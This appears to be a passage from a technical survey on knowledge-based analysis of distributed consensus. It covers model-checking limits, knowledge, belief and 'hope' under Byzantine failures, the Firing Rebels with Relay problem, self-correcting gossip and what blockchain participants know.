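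### The limits of automatic analysis

The experiments covered only very small systems. The researchers ran MCK on a desktop computer with a limit of ten minutes per case, and the table lists the largest cases that finished.

| Protocol or exchange | Task | Largest case finished | Time | Next case, not finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FloodSet | check | n = 6, t = 1 | 1 min 13 s | n = 6, t = 2 |
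| FloodSet | synthesise | n = 5, t = 2 | 2 min 42 s | n = 5, t = 3 |
| Counting FloodSet | check | n = 4, t = 4 | 28 s | n = 5, t = 1 |
| Counting FloodSet | synthesise | n = 4, t = 2 | 2 min 1 s | n = 4, t = 3 |
| Counting FloodSet with the previous count | check | n = 3, t = 3 | about 4½ min | n = 4, t = 1 |
| Dwork and Moses | check | n = 2, t = 2 | under 1 s | n = 3, t = 1 |
| Minimal exchange for EBA, crashes | synthesise | n = 3, t = 3 | about 3 min | n = 4, t = 1 |
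| Basic exchange for EBA, crashes | synthesise | n = 2, t = 2 | 4 s | n = 3, t = 1 |

More time would not have helped much. In early tests, a few more cases finished within five hours, but many others were still running after two days. MCK represents sets of states with binary decision diagrams, a compressed form of truth tables that tends to be practical only up to 100 to 200 yes-or-no variables. In each round, n processes send n(n − 1) messages, so adding even one process or one recorded number can push the number of variables past this limit. EBA scaled worse than SBA, although the EBA program P0 does not test for common knowledge.

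*Model Checking and Synthesis for Optimal Use of Knowledge in Consensus Protocols* therefore recommends using synthesis on the smallest cases to guess a general rule, then checking the rule on slightly larger cases before trying to prove it.

Checking that a protocol is correct is much easier than checking that it decides as early as possible. Correctness involves decisions and initial values but not knowledge, so MCK can use a faster method, which uses a solver for logical formulas to search for a counterexample. MCK took 2 minutes and 5 seconds to check Dwork and Moses's protocol this way for five processes and up to four crashes.

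## What can processes know when some of them may lie?

The optimal protocols for crashes and omissions all rely on faulty processes telling the truth in the messages they send. Under Byzantine failures, a process can no longer assume that what a message says is true. If failures can also corrupt memory, a process cannot fully rely on its own record either.

### Which earlier results still hold

*Agents' Knowledge and Its Limits in Byzantine Fault-Tolerant Distributed Systems* (Fruzsa, 2024) points out that the classic analyses of simultaneous and eventual Byzantine agreement (SBA and EBA) cover only crashes and omissions, although several have "Byzantine" in their titles. Fruzsa found one early attempt to go beyond these faults, by Michel in 1989, but it lets a faulty process behave only in ways that also occur in some correct execution.

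Some of the earlier arguments still work when processes lie, because they depend only on what nonfaulty processes do. Others compare runs of two protocols with the same failures, and it is not obvious what "the same failures" means when the failures are lies.

| Result for crashes or omissions | When processes may lie | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A simultaneous decision on v requires common knowledge that some process started with v | Holds in a stronger form: some *nonfaulty* process started with v | The proof uses only the behaviour of nonfaulty processes, and validity now concerns only their values |
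| No SBA protocol decides before time t + 1 − W, where W is the waste | Holds in runs where the only failures are crashes | A protocol that tolerates lies also tolerates crashes |
| The full-information program is an optimum for SBA | The proof fails | It compares runs with the same failures |
| Opt₀ and P1 are optimal for EBA | The protocols are no longer correct | If all nonfaulty processes start with 1, one false report of a 0 can make them decide 0 |

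The proof that EBA has no optimum protocol fails too, because it uses the 0-first protocol, which one false report can also mislead. Agreement also needs more processes. *A Sufficient Condition for Gaining Belief in Byzantine Fault-Tolerant Distributed Systems* (2023) gives the requirement as n ≥ 3t + 1, compared with n > t for crashes.

### Processes with false memories

Kuznets, Prosperi and colleagues (2019), in *Causality and Epistemic Reasoning in Byzantine Multi-Agent Systems*, use a framework that extends the model of runs and local states to arbitrary failures. Processes have no clock, and messages may get lost, take arbitrarily long or arrive in the wrong order. Each process records its own actions and the events it observes, such as the arrival of a message. At most t processes become faulty in a run, and a faulty process can

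- perform actions that its protocol does not allow,
- record events that did not happen, such as the arrival of a message that nobody sent, and
- record a different action from the one it performed, or none at all.

A false entry in the record looks exactly like a true one. The framework does not distinguish malice from malfunction, since both can produce the same behaviour.

In this framework, "correct" means "has not failed so far".

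### Why a process cannot know that it is correct

Fruzsa proves that a process in such a system can never know that it is correct or that any particular event really occurred. The proof formalises a thought experiment from philosophy, in which a brain in a vat receives signals that imitate a normal life.

Take any process i at any time m > 0 of any run. We can construct a second run as follows:

1. Process i is faulty from the first round. Whatever it recorded in the original run, it now records falsely, at the same times.
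2. All other processes remain in their initial states. They send nothing and observe nothing.

Process i has the same local state at time m in both runs. In the second run, i is faulty and none of the events in its record took place. So in the original run, i knows neither that it is correct nor that any of these events occurred.

The second run also shows that i cannot know that another process is faulty, because all the others are correct in that run. If t ≥ 2, we can make one of the others faulty as well, so i cannot know that any particular process is correct either. If t = 1, the one exception is that a process that discovers its own fault can conclude that all the others are correct.

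The proof has four assumptions:

- At least one process may fail.
- Any combination of false entries can replace the true entries in i's record.
- The other processes can remain inactive for any length of time, and can fail without doing anything.
- Every finite history constructed in this way can continue as a complete run of the system.

The second assumption is the crucial one. A faulty process that could lie to others but never misremember would still know which messages it had received. The third assumption is natural in asynchronous systems, but the result does not depend on asynchrony. Fruzsa cites later work that constructs the same scenario for synchronous processes, even with perfectly synchronised clocks.

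A process may still discover that it is faulty by comparing its recorded actions with its protocol. Facts that hold in every run, such as the limit t, also remain common knowledge. *Network Abstractions for Characterizing Communication Requirements in Asynchronous Distributed Systems* (2023) makes this point about advance information on how the network behaves.

### Belief and hope

By the knowledge of preconditions principle, a process that may act only after some event cannot act until it knows that the event occurred. But specifications usually restrict only correct processes, so a process usually needs to know only that if it is correct, then the event occurred.

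This is belief relative to being nonfaulty, Bᵢφ, with "correct so far" in place of "nonfaulty". Kuznets and colleagues add a weaker notion that they call hope:

Bᵢφ = Kᵢ(correctᵢ → φ)

Hᵢφ = correctᵢ → Bᵢφ

Process i hopes φ if it is faulty or believes φ. Fruzsa also defines credence, which is belief by a process that does not know it is faulty. Credence could be useful in systems where a malfunctioning process tries to limit the damage it causes.

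| Notion | If i is correct | If i is faulty |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge, Kᵢφ | φ is true | φ is true |
| Credence | φ is true | φ may be false |
| Belief, Bᵢφ | φ is true | φ may be false, and i believes everything if it knows that it is faulty |
| Hope, Hᵢφ | φ is true | holds for every φ |

For a correct process, credence, belief and hope are equivalent. Hope matters when one process reasons about another. Process i can rarely be sure that process j believes φ, because j might be faulty and have a false record that i cannot predict. But i can often be sure of Hⱼφ, which means that j believes φ unless j is faulty, so the useful nested condition is BᵢHⱼφ rather than BᵢBⱼφ.

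The definition of "everyone knows" for SBA already contained this idea, because requiring Bᵢφ to hold only for the nonfaulty processes amounts to requiring hope to hold for all processes.

Hope uses the same graph as SBA, with "correct" in place of "nonfaulty". A point where i is faulty has no edges labelled i, so i hopes everything there, even contradictions. Van Ditmarsch, Fruzsa and Kuznets showed in *A New Hope* (2022) that the resulting logic is KB4, a standard modal logic in which edges run both ways and two consecutive edges imply a direct one, but a point need not have an edge to itself. They also gave complete axioms for a logic that combines hope with knowledge, including common hope and common knowledge.

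A process may hope something without knowing that it does. For example, a faulty process hopes that 0 = 1, but it cannot tell that it is faulty, and a correct process would not hope that 0 = 1.

### How many reports are enough?

Suppose at most two of seven processes are faulty. Process 7 must determine whether an outside signal has reached any correct process, and other processes report to it directly.

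- If only processes 1 and 2 report the signal, both may be lying, so process 7 cannot believe them.
- If processes 1, 2 and 3 all report it, at least one of them never fails, and its report is true. Process 7 now believes that the signal occurred. It does not *know* this, because it may be faulty and have imagined all three reports.
- If process 7 already has proof that processes 5 and 6 are faulty, a single report from process 1 is enough. (This proof, too, depends on process 7 being correct.)

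In general, t + 1 matching reports are enough if they come directly from different processes. If the receiver has already identified d faulty processes, it needs only t + 1 − d reports from the others.

Counting reports is less reliable when other processes relay them. If the reports of processes 1, 2 and 3 all reach process 7 through process 4, process 4 may have invented all three. Kuznets and colleagues prove that a correct process can believe an event occurred only if news of it arrives through a chain of processes that were correct when they passed it on. Since the receiver cannot tell which processes are faulty, one such chain is not enough. In a run without failures, for every set of t other processes there must be a chain that starts at a real observation of the event and includes none of them.

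Even this condition does not guarantee belief. Kuznets and colleagues give an example with t = 2, in which two investigators each send their findings to process C through three aides. One aide of each investigator is faulty and delivers a false report, so C receives four matching true reports and two false ones.

Four is more than t, but C must also consider that all the aides may be honest and both investigators may be lying, telling different aides different things. C can rule this out and believe the four reports if, under the protocol, honest aides would have behaved differently after receiving such lies. Kuznets and colleagues conjecture that any sufficient condition must depend on the protocol.

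### Firing Rebels with Relay

Fruzsa, Kuznets and Schmid (2021), in *Fire!*, use hope to analyse a coordination problem that they call Firing Rebels with Relay. It is a simplified form of a broadcast method by Srikanth and Toueg, which other algorithms use to synchronise clocks and reach agreement. A signal called START may reach some processes at any time, and each process can perform an action called FIRE. The specification has three conditions:

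- Correctness: if at least 2t + 1 processes learn that START occurred at a correct process, all correct processes eventually fire.
- Unforgeability: if a correct process fires, START occurred at a correct process.
- Relay: if a correct process fires, all correct processes eventually fire.

"Learn" here means "come to believe". Unlike in the firing squad problem, the processes need not fire at the same time.

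Under crash failures, the problem is easy to solve. Each process fires and notifies all the others as soon as it observes START or receives a notification. If processes may lie, this protocol violates unforgeability, because a single false notification makes every process fire.

### Firing requires eventual common hope

Let *start* be the fact that some process that is still correct has observed START, and let *fire* be the fact that some process that is still correct has fired. We write E◇Hφ, eventual mutual hope, if each process hopes φ now or at some later time. Eventual common hope, C◇Hφ, is the greatest solution of

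X ≡ E◇H(φ ∧ X).

This is the same pattern as for eventual common knowledge. Now suppose that a correct process i has fired.

1. Process i remembers firing. If it is correct, its memory is accurate, so i believes *fire*.
2. By relay, whenever *fire* holds, every other process will at some time either have fired or be faulty. If it is correct and has fired, it believes *fire* too. So *fire* implies E◇H*fire*.
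3. By the induction rule, *fire* implies C◇H*fire*.
4. By unforgeability, *fire* implies *start*. It therefore also implies C◇H*start*.
5. Since i believes *fire*, it must believe *start* ∧ C◇H*start*.

This condition is also sufficient for unforgeability and relay. Suppose processes never fire before they believe *start* ∧ C◇H*start*, and always eventually fire once they believe it. A correct process has only true beliefs, so if it fires, *start* and C◇H*start* both hold. By the equation for eventual common hope, every other process will eventually hope both facts. A process that is correct at that time believes them, so it will fire unless it fails first.

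A process sometimes needs to believe *start* as well as C◇H*start* before it fires. If START is certain to reach every process at some time, then everyone will eventually believe *start*, and C◇H*start* holds from the beginning. A process that relied on C◇H*start* alone could then fire before START had occurred. If *start* might remain false forever, believing C◇H*start* implies believing *start*, so this cannot happen.

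### When a single level of hope is too little

Fruzsa and colleagues show that a simpler rule, with only one level of hope, can violate relay. Under this rule, a process fires as soon as it believes *start* ∧ E◇H*start*. Their example has three processes, at most one of which is faulty, and each process notifies the others when it observes START. A process believes *start* if it has observed START itself or received two notifications.

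Processes 1 and 2 are correct and both observe START. Process 3 is faulty and falsely tells process 2 that it observed START too, but sends nothing to process 1.

- Process 2 has heard from both of the others that they observed START. If either is correct, it did observe START and believes *start*. Process 2 therefore believes E◇H*start*, and it fires.
- Process 1 has heard only from process 2. As far as it can tell, process 2 may be lying and may have sent nothing to process 3. In that case process 3 would be correct but would receive only one notification, which is not enough. So process 1 does not believe E◇H*start*, and it never fires.

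The correctness condition removes this problem when there are at least 3t + 1 processes. Fruzsa and colleagues prove that in any such system that solves Firing Rebels with Relay, E◇H*start* implies C◇H*start*. Suppose E◇H*start* holds. At least 2t + 1 processes never fail, and each of them eventually believes *start*. Once they all do, the correctness condition guarantees that every correct process eventually fires. A correct process that fires must believe *start* ∧ E◇H*start*. So E◇H*start* implies E◇H(*start* ∧ E◇H*start*), and by the induction rule it implies C◇H*start*.

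One step in the published proof needs repair. If the only correct observer fails later, *start* becomes false, but the step assumes that *start* stays true as long as the believer is correct. The step is still valid if processes can fail without leaving any trace, because a process that believes *start* must then already have allowed for such failures.

### A protocol for four processes

The result does not directly give a protocol, but a simple protocol shows how processes can reach the required beliefs by counting. Let n = 4 and t = 1, and assume that every message between nonfaulty processes eventually arrives.

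- A process notifies all the others when it observes START or has received notifications from t + 1 = 2 other processes.
- It fires when 2t + 1 = 3 processes, possibly including itself, have sent notifications.

If process 4 is faulty, the outcome depends on how many of the other three observe START.

| Nonfaulty processes that observe START | What happens |
|---|---|
| None | Process 4 can send false notifications, but one is not enough to convince anyone, so no nonfaulty process fires |
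| Process 1 | If process 4 is silent, no nonfaulty process fires. If process 4 notifies process 2, then process 2 has two notifications and sends its own. Process 3 then has two as well, and all three fire |
| Processes 1 and 2 | Process 3 receives two notifications and sends its own, and all three fire |

In the middle row, process 4 can influence whether the others fire, but it cannot make only some of them fire. If a nonfaulty process has counted three notifications, at least two came from nonfaulty processes, which sent them to everyone. All nonfaulty processes therefore receive enough notifications to send their own, and then all of them can count three. Unforgeability holds because the first nonfaulty process to send a notification can have received at most one false notification, so it must have observed START itself.

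### Correcting a single false message

*Self-Correcting Gossip Protocols* (Cignarale, van Ditmarsch and colleagues, 2026) studies a milder problem, in which processes are honest but one message may contain an error. Each of n processes has a secret, either 0 or 1. Processes call each other in pairs and exchange everything they have heard, until they all know every secret. Without errors, this takes at least 2n − 4 calls, or 16 for ten processes. Ten processes need at least 53 calls for everyone to know that everyone knows all the secrets.

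If one transmission error is possible, a process can hold the right value after a call without knowing that it is right. For example, process 1 may hear process 2's secret correctly and directly from process 2, but it can't rule out that the error occurred in that call.

- After one call in which it hears 1, it cannot rule out an error.
- If it hears 1 again in a second call, at most one of the two messages can be wrong. Since they agree, both are right, and process 1 knows the secret.
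- If it hears 0 in the second call, one of the two messages was wrong. No further error is possible, so a third call settles the matter, and process 1 discards the false value.

Process 1 can gain knowledge here, not just belief, because its own record is reliable. Cignarale and colleagues show that processes can correct such errors without a central authority, though this may take more calls than when there are no errors. They leave larger numbers of errors and Byzantine processes to future work.

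Other recent work proves properties of Byzantine protocols without a knowledge operator. In *TPTL-DIST*, Enríquez Mendoza, Speight and Rahli (2026) present a logic of time whose basic statements include "process i received this message" and "process i is correct". They used it for a computer-checked proof that Pistis, a broadcast protocol that tolerates Byzantine failures, delivers messages on time.

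### What participants in a blockchain know

A blockchain, such as Bitcoin's, is a public ledger that many computers maintain together. In *A Knowledge-Based Analysis of the Blockchain Protocol* (2017), Halpern and Pass characterise what a blockchain's participants know. Their variant of common knowledge allows for participants who join and leave, for uncertainty about who is following the protocol, and for guarantees that hold only with high probability.

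The newest entries in a participant's ledger may still change, but deep enough entries are stable. If an honest participant has a stable entry, all honest participants will have it within a known time and keep it from then on. Common knowledge in this sense therefore requires that all honest participants will know the fact within that time and continue to know it, that they will all know this as well, and so on.

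Halpern and Pass find that this is enough for some contracts, such as one that allows each party to act a little later than the other. It is not enough for a contract that requires both parties to act at exactly the same moment, because that would take ordinary common knowledge.
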